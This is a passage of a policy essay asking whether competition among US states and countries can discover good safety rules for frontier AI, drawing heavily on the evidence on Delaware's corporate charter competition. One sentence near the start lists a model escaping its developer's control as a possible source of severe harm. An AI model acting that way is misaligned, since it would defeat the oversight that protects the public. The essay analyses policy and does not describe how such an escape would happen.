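# Can competition between jurisdictions discover good safety rules for frontier AI?

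## How competition between jurisdictions is supposed to find good rules

Jurisdictional competition occurs when states or countries offer different rules and companies, people or investment can move among them. Economists and lawyers have used the idea to explain how towns set their taxes, why so many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and how countries attract capital. Some of them also argue that governments learn from this competition which rules work, because better rules attract followers and worse ones lose them. Several writers have recently extended this claim to artificial intelligence.

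For competition between states to find good safety rules, someone has to be able to tell which rules work better. Suppose two American states regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models. One requires each company to publish a safety plan and report incidents, and the other requires an outside audit before a new model goes on sale. After ten years without a disaster, a legislator in a third state could not tell which rule was better. Both rules may have worked, or a disaster may have been unlikely under any rule. The companies may even have followed the audit rule everywhere, because one procedure is cheaper to run than two, in which case the states never tested different rules. She would have better evidence about company law, because share prices react within days when a company changes its legal home.

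Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, though each law has its own definitions. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the worries behind AI safety bills as ranging from job losses to human extinction. A safety rule here is a legal duty meant to lower the chance of severe harm, meaning many deaths or very large damage. Such harm could come, for instance, from a biological weapon or cyberattack that someone built with a model's help, or from a model that escapes its developer's control. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is one law that sets safety rules. According to the policy group Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees.

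Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, comes closest to arguing outright that such rules should be left to competition. Nobody knows the best arrangements for a new industry, she argues, so companies and governments have to experiment, and rival arrangements reveal which of them serves society best. She thinks the worst outcome would be a quick convergence on one global set of rules. Her evidence is broadband, where strict European rules on open access led, she writes, to less and later investment in new fixed lines than looser American rules did. But prevented catastrophes can't be counted the way investment in cables can after a few years. People who want more AI law also appeal to experiment. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, defends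 the states as "laboratories of democracy" whose strength is speed and closeness to local needs.

### Five steps

For competition to find a good rule, five things have to happen.

1. Rules differ. Jurisdictions try more than one answer to the same problem.
2. Companies choose among the rules, or governments experiment with them.
3. The chooser bears the results. Whoever picks a bad rule pays for it, and whoever picks a good one gains.
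4. People can observe the results. Some feedback signal, such as a share price, an accident count or a test result, shows how well the rule works, and someone can tell the rule's effect from luck.
5. Good rules last and spread, because governments keep them, copy them and drop the others.

In *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, the economists Vanberg and Kerber (1994) use a shorter scheme from evolutionary biology: variation, selection and retention. Jurisdictions compete for labour and capital through their rules. Those with better rules gain, and the rest come under pressure to imitate them. Selection here includes two requirements that are worth considering separately for safety rules: whoever chooses a rule must bear its results, and people must be able to observe those results. Vanberg and Kerber note that selection among rules depends on people's perception of success,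 which can be mistaken. A state with a weak safety rule could gain data centres, jobs and tax revenue for years, and its rule would look successful by every visible measure.

There is at least plenty of variation in proposed rules. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, 2026) cites a tracker kept by the national organisation of state legislatures, which shows that by March 2026 lawmakers in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced over 800 AI bills in that year's session. The total for 2025 was more than 1,000. The foundation sees the number as a sign of haste, since few legislators have had time to study costs and benefits. Someone who thinks competition discovers good rules would answer that legislators cannot know the costs and benefits in advance. But most bills do not become law, and an AI bill need not concern severe harm,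 so the count is a poor measure of how many different frontier safety rules are being tried.

### Hayek: competition finds what nobody knew

The phrase "discovery procedure" comes from a 1968 lecture by the economist Friedrich Hayek, translated into English as Hayek (2002), *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He argues that holding a sports event, an examination or a poetry prize would be absurd if we knew the winner beforehand. Competition therefore makes sense only where we don't know the outcome, and it is useful because it finds "facts which, if the procedure did not exist, would remain unknown". In a market, prices direct people's attention to where a search might be profitable, and people who guess wrong lose money. Hayek describes the way people's plans adjust to one another as negative feedback, a term he connects with the study of self-organising systems in the natural sciences.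 He insists that the plans come to fit together precisely because some people's expectations fail.

The argument originally concerned goods and services. Vanberg and Kerber later extend it to laws by treating legislators as a kind of entrepreneur, since they too act on guesses about which rule will solve a problem. Wohlgemuth (2007), in *Learning through Institutional Competition*, calls rules fallible hypotheses and on that basis distinguishes consecutive from parallel experiments. A single country can try only one version of a law at a time and learns by comparing before with after, while several jurisdictions can try several versions at once. The difference is large for AI, because the models change so much in a year that a before-and-after comparison mostly measures the change in the models.

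Hayek's argument is hard to apply to safety rules for two reasons. First, he concedes that nobody can verify the merits of competition in the cases where it is of interest, because an observer would have to know the relevant facts already to tell how many of them it found. He relies instead on a comparison between whole societies, and thinks those that use competition have historically done better. That may be good enough for bread and steel, but it gives a legislator no way to check whether competition has settled on the right audit rule. Second, competition works by letting people learn from losses. When a baker misjudges demand and goes bankrupt, other bakers take note with little harm to everyone else, but a safety rule that fails in the way its drafters feared could kill thousands of people before anyone took note.

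*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), a philosophical reply to Hayek, argues that if the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, a procedure that speeds up innovation has an ambiguous effect on the common good, because it also brings unwanted consequences sooner.

### Tiebout: moving as a way of voting

Charles Tiebout, an American economist, addressed the narrower problem of how much a government should spend on public goods. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market could settle this, because a sensible person understates how much he wants a park and hopes that others will pay for it. Tiebout (1956) replied in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people reveal which local public goods they want by choosing where to live, much as shoppers reveal what they want by buying. A family leaving the city, for example, can choose a suburb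 with good schools or one with a municipal golf course.

Tiebout listed the conditions under which this would work perfectly. People must be fully mobile, know every community's taxes and services, and have many communities to choose from. Jobs must not tie them to a place, so he suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends. No community's services can help or harm its neighbours. Each bundle of services must have a best community size, which he illustrates with a beach that has room for 13,000 residents. Communities below that size must seek newcomers, and those above it must discourage them.

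Of Tiebout's assumptions, the most important for AI is that one town's choices don't affect its neighbours, and he acknowledged that it can fail. A town benefits if the next town sprays its elms against disease, and suffers if the next town polices badly. Where such spillovers are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated", giving the state police and the FBI as examples. The founding paper on competition among governments already contains a case for moving some tasks to a higher level of government.

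Frontier AI developers also differ from the families in Tiebout's model. A family that picks a town with poor policing bears the risk of crime itself, but a developer that picks a state without an audit rule saves the cost of the audit, while most of the people its model could hurt live elsewhere and had no part in the choice. Wohlgemuth also fairly objects that Tiebout's towns don't discover anything, since the model fixes their taxes and services and people sort themselves among them. Tiebout explains how choice can match people to existing rules, but explaining the search for rules nobody has tried requires Hayek's account of competition.

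### Brandeis: the state as laboratory

The American version of the idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). A 1925 Oklahoma law forbade anyone to make or sell ice without a licence, and let regulators refuse one where existing plants met the need. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued a man named Liebmann, who had none. The majority held that the state could not close an ordinary trade in this way. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether such controls were wise, and that the way to find out was trial and error: "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory". People who quote him often leave out his condition that the state try its experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

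Ice met Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment not put the rest of the country at risk unusually well. His footnotes explain that freight was expensive relative to the value of ice, and that a carload shrank and spoiled if a small town took a week to use it up. If Oklahoma got its ice law wrong, the harm fell on Oklahomans. AI models aren't tied to one place in this way. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) observes that in a digital economy, nearly every law that affects people in one state may also affect people in others. Brandeis's other condition, that the citizens choose the experiment, is just as easy to lose, because when a company picks the state, the state's citizens may get an experiment they didn't ask for.

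The case also shows how hard it was to judge the results of a small, local experiment, even one whose product everyone could see. The company's lawyers told the Court that service had noticeably improved since 1925 and credited the law. Liebmann's lawyers agreed that service had improved, but said the ice makers could and should have made all the improvements without the law. Before anyone had settled whether the law worked, Arkansas had passed a similar act, and legislators in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas had introduced bills.

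### Three kinds of competition

Writers use "regulatory competition" for at least three different processes, and evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

Companies can sometimes choose which jurisdiction's law applies to them. The standard example is charter competition, in which US states compete to be companies' legal home, since a company may incorporate in any state wherever it operates. *A Choice-of-Law Alternative to Federal Preemption of State Privacy Law* (Harper and Manne, 2024) proposes something similar for privacy. Congress would require every state to honour contracts in which a company and its customer choose which state's privacy law applies. A national company could then follow one state's law, and the states would compete to write the best one. The proposal makes some sense for privacy, because the customer is a party to the contract and can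 take her business elsewhere. Applied to severe AI harm, it would leave out the people who matter most, bystanders who have no contract with the developer.

Governments can also learn from one another's experiments without anyone moving, as in Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories. Vanberg and Kerber call this political selection, and distinguish it from the market-type selection that occurs when people or firms relocate. Voters can compare their own government with a neighbour's, which economists call yardstick competition. Wohlgemuth thinks comparison and relocation reinforce each other, since someone who could leave has a reason to study the alternatives. Policy experiments don't require a federal constitution. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, describes Chinese local governments playing a pivotal part in trying out AI policies under a far more centralised state. But legislators don't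 keep the gain from a good law as a company's owners keep the profit from a good decision, and Vanberg and Kerber admit that the incentive to search for better rules may be rather weak.

Finally, a jurisdiction can set a market-access rule, which applies to any company that sells or operates in its territory, wherever the company is based. A company can escape the rule only by staying out. If the market is big enough, companies may adopt the rule worldwide and other governments may copy it. When this happens with European Union rules, it is known as the Brussels Effect. Howell fears that the EU's AI Act will end the competition between jurisdictions in this way before anyone knows which rules are best. She has a point about learning, because if every developer follows the European rule everywhere, there is no other rule to compare it with. But a rule with that reach is also hard to evade,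 which matters a lot when the danger is severe. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes governments and companies as trading off two risks: regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between regimes, and fragmentation, in which the regimes drift apart.

### Race to the top, race to the bottom

People who expect a race to the top think competition pushes rules toward serving the people the rules affect, while people who expect a race to the bottom think it pushes them toward serving whoever chooses the jurisdiction. The two sides have little to disagree about in Tiebout's suburbs, where the residents who choose a suburb are also the people its rules affect. They disagree when a company chooses the jurisdiction and other people bear the consequences.

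Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that there is a race to the bottom wherever firms can choose their jurisdiction freely, and that AI will widen the choice because work done by software can move between data centres. It cites the moves of Tesla and SpaceX from Delaware to Texas. Those moves show that companies can leave, but not whether they left for better or worse rules. Vanberg and Kerber argue more cautiously that whatever survives a competition has succeeded in the environment that selected it, but whether it is desirable depends on the rules of the contest. Wohlgemuth adds that economists' formal models can produce a race to the top or to the bottom, depending mostly on the modeller's assumptions.

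AI writers also use "race to the bottom" to describe a race between companies. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), it means developers sacrificing safety to get the next product out first. That race could be just as intense even if every state had the same law. Competition among jurisdictions might speed it up or slow it down. Theory alone can't settle which, so the evidence to look at comes from areas where states have long competed for companies and someone has measured the results.

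## How US states compete for company charters

A car maker in Michigan can get its charter, the document that creates the company, from Delaware without employing anyone there. According to *The States as a Laboratory* (Romano 2005), it only has to file with the state's secretary of state and have a local agent who can accept legal papers for it.

A company's choice of where to incorporate matters because the states have agreed to follow the internal affairs doctrine. Under this rule, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company's shareholders, directors and managers, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. That law determines, for example, whether shareholders can sue directors who approved a merger carelessly. On pollution, wages and product safety, the company must still follow the laws of the states where it operates. Romano points out that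 the states could have agreed on a different rule. In most of continental Europe, she writes, company law followed a company's physical home, and American state securities law applies wherever someone buys or sells the shares. A company with investors in all fifty states could therefore face fifty securities laws, but it is subject to only one state's company law.

Before a company sells shares to the public, its founders and early investors choose which state will charter it. They are about to sell part of what they own, so a law that buyers distrust should lower the price they get. Once the shares are public, the board of directors must recommend any move to another state, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it (Kahan 2023, *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*). Managers who dominate the board can therefore block a move by not proposing it,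 even if it would help shareholders. It is harder for them to push through a move that would hurt shareholders, who can vote it down.

### From New Jersey to Delaware

New Jersey was the first state to lead the market for company charters. In the late nineteenth century it loosened the limits on how companies could raise capital and combine with one another. In *The Origins of the Market for Corporate Law*, Sanga (2022) assembled new data on companies of the period and argues against the usual story that Delaware took over only because New Jersey repealed its liberal laws in 1913. He also argues that the U.S. Supreme Court always opposed a national market for charters, contrary to the common belief that the Court created it.

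If New Jersey's mistake doesn't explain Delaware's lead, good law might, but companies also imitate each other. *Network Effects in Corporate Governance* (Sanga, 2020) followed more than 22,000 public companies from 1930 to 2010 and found that other companies' choices influenced them more than changes in the law did. One unexpected legal shock raised Delaware's long-run share from 30 to 74 percent, and Sanga attributes most of the rise to later companies following earlier ones. Kahan, who dates the shock to 1985 and 1986, cautions that further legal changes in the next few years could account for part of the rise. Companies have good reasons to follow others to Delaware, because lawyers and investors know its law best and its courts have already answered more of the questions that come up. But since many companies only copied others, Delaware's popularity is a poor measure of the quality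 of its rules.

Delaware also has an unusual reason to keep companies happy. Romano reports that incorporation fees supplied an average of 17 percent of its tax revenue over several decades. More recently, Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, in *Is “DExit” real?*, put the franchise tax, an annual charge on companies with a Delaware charter, at roughly 30 percent of the state's operating budget. Romano thinks this dependence makes Delaware trustworthy. A company that takes a state's charter risks the state later changing the rules to the company's disadvantage, and a small state that would have to cut public services if companies left can't afford to do that. Delaware also has a specialised court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, whose expertise would lose most of its value if the business went elsewhere.

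### Managers, shareholders and the direction of the race

William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, started the modern debate over this competition in 1974. He thought that managers effectively decide where a company incorporates, so states that want the revenue write laws that please managers at shareholders' expense. He called this a race to the bottom and wanted federal minimum standards to stop it.

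Ralph Winter, another law professor, answered in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital markets. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, which would then have to raise capital on worse terms than their rivals. The low share price would also attract a buyer, who could take over the company, replace its managers and profit when the price recovered. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have reason to choose a state whose law investors like.

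Laws that protect managers from takeovers weaken Winter's mechanism, because takeovers are one of the punishments he relies on. Lucian Bebchuk, the best-known recent critic of charter competition, built his case on such conflicts between managers and shareholders. Suppose a manager owns 1 percent of a company worth $10 billion, and a law that makes takeovers harder lowers the company's value by half a percent, or $50 million. She loses $500,000 on her shares. If her job pays several million dollars a year and the law makes it much safer, she comes out ahead, while the other shareholders lose $49.5 million. A law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost her $10 million, and she would probably oppose it.

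In *The Market for Corporate Law* (2006), Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk turned this reasoning into a formal model of states selling law to companies. In their model, competition produces the best rules on matters that have little effect on managers' private benefits, but not on matters that affect them a lot, such as takeovers.

Kahan thinks the two camps disagree less than it appears. Bebchuk holds that managers will accept a law that lowers a company's value only if the loss is not too large relative to their own gain. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, leading defenders of the race to the top, agree with him that managers regularly choose takeover defences that lower value. Kahan concludes that the direction of the race depends mostly on who holds power inside each company. He also doubts that shareholders are as easy to fool as Bebchuk's side once assumed, because large funds now hold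 much of the stock, vote on the same questions at many companies, and can hire advisers to study those questions.

### Do most states compete at all?

Both camps assumed that many states were competing for charters. Kahan and Kamar (2002) tested this in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* by calculating what each state would earn from one more public company. Their example company had 100 million authorised shares and $600 million in assets, and did no business in the state that chartered it. Delaware would collect $150,000 a year from it, Georgia $5,000, and every other state less than $1,000, with many getting under $50. Even if Georgia attracted 2,000 public companies, fifteen times its share at the time, it would gain less than $9 million a year.

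Nevada, reputedly Delaware's main rival, earned about $26,200 a year in extra fees from public companies. The gains to local lawyers were also modest. Kahan and Kamar estimated that Delaware's position brought its lawyers an extra $227 million in revenue in 2001, about as much as one large law firm outside New York took in. They concluded that only Delaware was making a serious effort to compete for charters.

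Romano replies that the other states compete defensively, because their local lawyers press for up-to-date laws to keep clients from leaving for Delaware. Kahan and Kamar answer that a state has even less to gain from keeping the few public companies it already has. They add that no state set out to copy Delaware's success because a court like Delaware's would need a constitutional amendment in most states, and plaintiffs' lawyers would fight the loss of juries. Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue instead that Delaware would quickly copy any improvement, so a challenger could never win enough companies to make the effort worthwhile. On either account, a state that invents a better rule may earn almost nothing from it.

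### How fifty states settled on one wording

Romano's study of how laws spread is the best evidence that states learn from one another. She counted how many states had adopted each of several company laws, year by year. A few states moved first, many followed, and a few came late, so the running total formed an S-shaped curve over time. Economists find the same curve when a new technology spreads, and interpret it as a sign of competition. Delaware was often the second or third state to adopt a new law. Romano suggests that it sometimes let another state go first so that it could better judge how to respond.

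Her most detailed case began with a shortage of insurance. From 1984 the price of insurance for company directors rose steeply while the coverage shrank. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court made matters worse in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, holding that outside directors had breached their duty of care by approving a merger without learning enough about what the company was worth. Companies feared that good people would refuse to serve on boards. Legislatures tried three remedies:

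- Indiana changed the standard for everyone in April 1986, so that directors were liable only for recklessness or wilful misconduct.
- Delaware, the same year, let each company's shareholders vote to limit or remove directors' liability for negligence in the company's charter.
- Virginia, in 1987, capped damages at $100,000 or the director's pay from the company in the previous year, whichever was greater. The idea came from the American Law Institute, a respected body of lawyers and judges.

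Of the first 35 states to act, 29 chose Delaware's approach, although some commentators had expected the Indiana statute to become the model. Only Virginia adopted the cap, and it later added a Delaware-style provision. By 2005, 46 of the 50 states had a Delaware-style provision. Romano argues that a race to the bottom would have favoured Indiana's version, which protected directors at once without asking shareholders. This is a fair point about the form of the law, but the two versions had much the same effect in practice, because nearly all companies that asked their shareholders for permission to remove the liability got it.

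Unsuccessful wordings also disappeared. About thirty states use the American Bar Association's Model Business Corporation Act as a template. William Carney found 30 of its provisions that no more than half the states had adopted, and Romano found that 24 of these had no counterpart in Delaware's code. The Model Act's drafters later deleted six of the 30, none of which had a counterpart in Delaware's code.

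Kahan and Kamar reject the S-curve as evidence of competition. Laws on health, education, highways and civil rights spread in the same pattern, and states don't pass civil rights laws to collect incorporation fees. They write that almost any kind of information, including rumours, spreads that way. This objection is less damaging than it seems to the idea that states can discover good rules, because a state that copies its neighbour's better law has learned something whether or not it wanted to attract the neighbour's companies.

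The speed of the copying is more troubling. Thirty-five states had acted by 1987, within about two years of *Van Gorkom*, which was too soon to see whether directors who no longer feared lawsuits would grow careless. Lawyers in several states warned that clients would leave if the legislature did not match Delaware, and legislators responded to this demand before they had evidence of the rule's results. Demand was a reasonable substitute for evidence in this case, because the shareholders who would suffer from careless directors had to approve the clause, and large investors who often opposed managers' other proposals supported it.

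The same procedure did worse with laws against hostile takeovers, in which a buyer makes an offer directly to shareholders without the managers' approval. Shareholders usually get a large premium in a takeover, and managers often lose their jobs. Yet 37 states passed a first round of restrictions in 13 years, and when the Supreme Court struck down one such law in 1982, legislatures drafted new kinds. They were often protecting a single local company. Pennsylvania, for example, designed one of its statutes for Scott Paper, which was trying to keep out a Canadian investor. Unions, which normally ignore company law, lobbied alongside the managers because they feared for local jobs.

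Delaware was the thirtieth state to pass a second-round law, and Romano credits it with restraining the others. Many of these laws made a successful hostile buyer wait some years before merging with the company. Before Delaware acted, seven states had chosen a five-year wait and two a three-year wait. Delaware chose three years, and ten of the thirteen states that acted after 1988 did the same. Romano also doubts that Congress would have done better, because most of the takeover bills introduced there followed the same pattern and often came from members with a company at home facing a takeover threat.

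### Nevada, Texas and Senate Bill 21

Nevada began competing seriously for charters in 2003, when it raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100. Since then, according to research by Michal Barzuza that Kahan describes, it has attracted companies that want very lax law. About 6 or 7 percent of companies that incorporate outside their home state choose Nevada. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (2015), using incorporation decisions from 1995 to 2013, found that most companies dislike laws that shield managers. The minority that want such laws were enough to support Nevada's charter business.

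Nevada's pitch became much more attractive in January 2024, when Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled a $56 billion pay award from Tesla to its chief executive, Elon Musk. The judge found that Musk controlled the negotiation even though he held only 21.9 percent of the shares, and that most of the directors were not independent of him. Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June, and Musk urged other companies never to incorporate in Delaware. Dropbox, Roblox and others moved their charters to Nevada.

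Nevada and Texas then changed their laws to attract more companies. Hoggatt and colleagues, lawyers at A&O Shearman, describe the 2025 legislation. In Nevada, directors and officers are now liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. Texas lets a company bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which the company may set as high as 3 percent. On the day Tesla moved to Texas, 3 percent of its stock was worth more than $17 billion.

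Delaware responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which covers deals where a controlling shareholder or a manager stands on both sides, such as when a company buys assets from its largest owner. According to *Open for Business* by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, Delaware courts had applied their most lenient review only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of disinterested shareholders had approved such a deal. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) adds that companies were also unhappy with the *Match Group* decision, which extended the strict review of deals with controlling shareholders. Under the new law, approval by either disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders is enough to protect most of these deals from lawsuits, and only deals that take a company private need both. The law also excludes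 anyone with less than about a third of the votes from counting as a controlling shareholder, so Musk would not have counted, and it narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records.

The law applied to deals already made, unless a lawsuit was pending by February 17, 2025. Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged it while suing over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder, as Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* recounts. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully taken away the Court of Chancery's powers and his right to sue. On February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears such cases and decides whether a deal met the conditions, and that the constitution did not protect Rutledge's expectation that the old law would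 continue. It compared the new provisions to the 1986 directors' liability law, which nobody had challenged on these grounds. By then the court had also overturned the ruling on Musk's pay, though only on the remedy.

It is too early to say whether Senate Bill 21 kept companies in Delaware. *DExit Trends*, by the consulting firm Analysis Group, counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, and five that arrived. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, after the bill had been in force for most of a year, and seven of those twelve went to Texas. Delaware's share of new stock market listings was over 80 percent from 2022 to 2024, fell to 77 percent in 2025, and recovered to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. By value, its share in those six months was 7 percent, because SpaceX, which listed at $1.77 trillion, had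 a Texas charter. Overall, few companies have left, and *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that history gave legislators less reason to fear an exodus than the bill's supporters claimed.

Delaware responded quickly, and on the kind of question where Bebchuk's side expects competition to go wrong. Kahan had noted that managers who own large blocks of shares care less about takeovers than about rules that make it hard to sue them for dealing with their own company. The companies that left fit his description. In half of the twelve departures in early 2026, one shareholder held more than a third of the votes, and in four, one shareholder held an outright majority. Michael Dell held 78 percent of the votes at Dell, so the other shareholders could vote on the move to Texas but could not have stopped it.

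### Why company law is easy to learn from

Even with these faults, company law gives observers advantages that are rare elsewhere. There are far more companies than frontier AI developers. In June 2026 Analysis Group counted 3,579 listed American companies worth more than $250 million, and Kahan cites a count of 607 changes of legal home between 1995 and 2013. The comparison is also fairly clean, because under the internal affairs doctrine a company that moves its charter changes the law that governs its managers, but little else changes, and it keeps the same factories, staff and customers. Shares trade every day, so the price quickly reflects investors' judgement of a move.

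The people who judge a state's company law are mostly the people it can hurt. A shareholder who expects a lax law to cost her money can vote against moving the company's charter to that state, and the opponents sometimes win. In June 2026, a proposal to move the aircraft maker Archer Aviation's charter to Texas got only 31 percent support from shareholders. A shareholder who loses the vote can still sell, though the share price may already have fallen because of the move.

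Some of the harm may nevertheless fall on people who own no shares. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) points out that scholars have studied tax havens closely but have written almost nothing on how a company's choice of state can make it easier or harder to break other laws. Its examples of corporate misconduct include coal mine explosions and aircraft crashes. If a state's company law leaves directors with less to fear when they ignore safety rules, miners and passengers, who have no vote on the charter, bear part of the harm.

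## What the evidence on charter competition shows

For more than forty years, researchers have used daily share prices and data on thousands of companies to study whether competition for corporate charters gives shareholders good law. Most have studied Delaware. If Delaware leads because its law is better, its companies should be worth more than similar companies elsewhere, and a company's shares should rise when it announces a move there. Economists have tested both predictions many times and still disagree. This matters for other kinds of rules too, because competition may find a good rule without anyone being able to prove it, and may fail to remove a rule that investors can see is bad.

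### Two ways to put a value on a law

An event study measures how far a share price moved when some news came out, compared with how far one would have expected it to move anyway. Researchers start with the months before the news and estimate how the share usually moves with the whole market. Beta is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves 1 percent, and alpha is its average daily gain when the market stands still. Then, for the day of the news:

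*abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)*

Suppose a share has an alpha of zero and a beta of 2. On a day when the market rises 1 percent, the share should rise 2 percent. If the company announces a move to Delaware that morning and the share rises 3 percent, the extra 1 percent is the abnormal return. A single share can easily move that much for unrelated reasons, so researchers average over many companies that moved at different times and hope the unrelated news cancels out. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) explains that the method assumes prices take in new information as soon as it is public. Researchers therefore need to know the exact day investors learned of the move, and the news has to have surprised those investors.

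The other method compares companies at a single point in time, using Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the book value or replacement cost of its assets. If investors value a company at $1.5 billion and its assets stand at $1 billion, its Q is 1.5. If Delaware companies had a premium of 5 percent, a Delaware company would have a Q of 1.575 where an otherwise identical company elsewhere had 1.5. This method can include every listed company, whereas an event study covers only those that move, but it is hard to find companies that are otherwise identical.

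### Are Delaware companies worth more?

Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, compared Delaware companies with similar companies chartered elsewhere, controlling for size, industry, profitability, investment opportunities and managers' shareholdings. Over 1981 to 1996 as a whole, the Delaware companies were worth about 5 percent more. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which Daines attributed to Delaware law putting fewer obstacles in buyers' way.

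Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, broke down Daines's results by year and found that the premium varied widely, from 12 percent in 1986 to 5 percent in 1987, and from 4 percent in 1991 to 12 percent in 1992. In five of the sixteen years it was too small to distinguish from zero. They argue that Delaware law cannot have improved and worsened that quickly, and suspect that investors' taste for the kind of company that picks Delaware was changing instead. Sampling error could also explain some of the variation. If researchers can't distinguish 5 percent from zero, the margin of error is at least 5 points either way, and a steady premium of 7 or 8 percent could have produced the figures for both 1986 and 1987.

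Guhan Subramanian, a law professor at Harvard, redid the analysis with later data. Bebchuk and colleagues report that his working paper found a premium of 3 percent in 1991 to 1993, 2 percent in 1994 to 1996, and none afterwards. The published version, *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), found that only small Delaware companies had been worth more, and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of his sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002.

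Subramanian had trouble explaining why the Delaware premium would vanish in 1997. His working paper pointed to three takeover fights in which Delaware companies held off hostile buyers, which may have persuaded investors that a Delaware board could refuse to sell. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt this, because Delaware's courts had largely settled the point several years earlier. Romano suggests that other states may have caught up by copying Delaware's code. She also notes that Daines included only companies with at least five years of data, while Subramanian did not. In her view, this difference could push the results in either direction.

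Some later studies found that Delaware companies were worth less. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that Delaware companies had a lower average Q in the 1990s after allowing for each company's own governance arrangements. Anne Anderson, Jill Brown and Parveen Gupta report a similar reversal in *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They used sixteen years of data on all companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Delaware companies had the higher Q, but the effect turned negative when they added fixed effects (statistical controls for lasting differences between groups) and included companies that trade in the United States but are incorporated abroad.

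That reversal depends partly on which jurisdictions Delaware is compared with. Some American companies incorporated abroad to avoid US tax on their foreign profits, and their tax savings are not evidence that Delaware's company law is worse than Ohio's.

Jere Francis and Michael Yu used a different measure, the return that investors demand for holding a company's shares, which they inferred from its share price and forecast earnings. According to *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies chartered in Delaware between 1990 and 2006 were worth less than companies chartered in their home states. Companies chartered outside both Delaware and their home state were also worth less, by about the same amount, so Francis and Yu describe the gap as a premium for staying home rather than a penalty for choosing Delaware. They add that Delaware companies are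 larger and riskier, so the state's law may have had nothing to do with their lower value.

### Companies choose their state

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because companies are not assigned to states at random. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that if a Delaware charter added 5 percent to a company's value, a billion-dollar company chartered in Ohio could gain $50 million by holding a vote and filing some papers. Many companies never do it. They must differ in some other way, such as having weaker managers or a conflict between managers and shareholders, and that difference could explain why they are worth less.

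There is also evidence that researchers don't know what distinguishes companies that choose Delaware from those that don't. Bebchuk and Cohen tried to predict which companies choose Delaware using the kind of financial data Daines used, and could explain only 13 percent of the variation. New York law firms may steer their clients to Delaware, and companies with New York lawyers may also tend to have more sophisticated and ambitious managers. Such companies would be worth more wherever they were incorporated.

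The 13 percent figure doesn't by itself disprove the premium. If many founders chose Delaware only because their lawyer happened to know its forms, the choice would be close to random, and Daines's comparison would be a good one. The comparison is biased only if the unmeasured reasons for choosing Delaware also affect a company's value. Daines tried to address this by comparing mature companies with one another and by controlling for the prestige of the bank that first sold a company's shares, and he still found the premium in both tests. Bebchuk and colleagues answer that companies with equally prestigious bankers still made different choices for some reason, and that a company's current state of incorporation also reflects decisions it made after its shares first went on sale.

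### What happens to the price when a company moves

Event studies avoid part of this problem by following the same company through a change of state. Bebchuk and colleagues list eight of them and set aside the two earliest as unreliable. One of those, for instance, counted share price gains over the two years before a company moved. The other six used more standard methods:

| Published | Companies that moved | Average abnormal return |
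|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 150 | +4.18% |
| 1988 | 30 | +0.27% |
| 1989 | 32 | +1.04% |
| 1989 | 36 | +0.93% |
| 1995 | 145 | +0.97% |
| 1998 | 294 | −0.15% |

Weighted by the number of companies, the six studies average 1.16 percent. Much of that comes from Romano's own 1985 study. The other five average about 0.3 percent.

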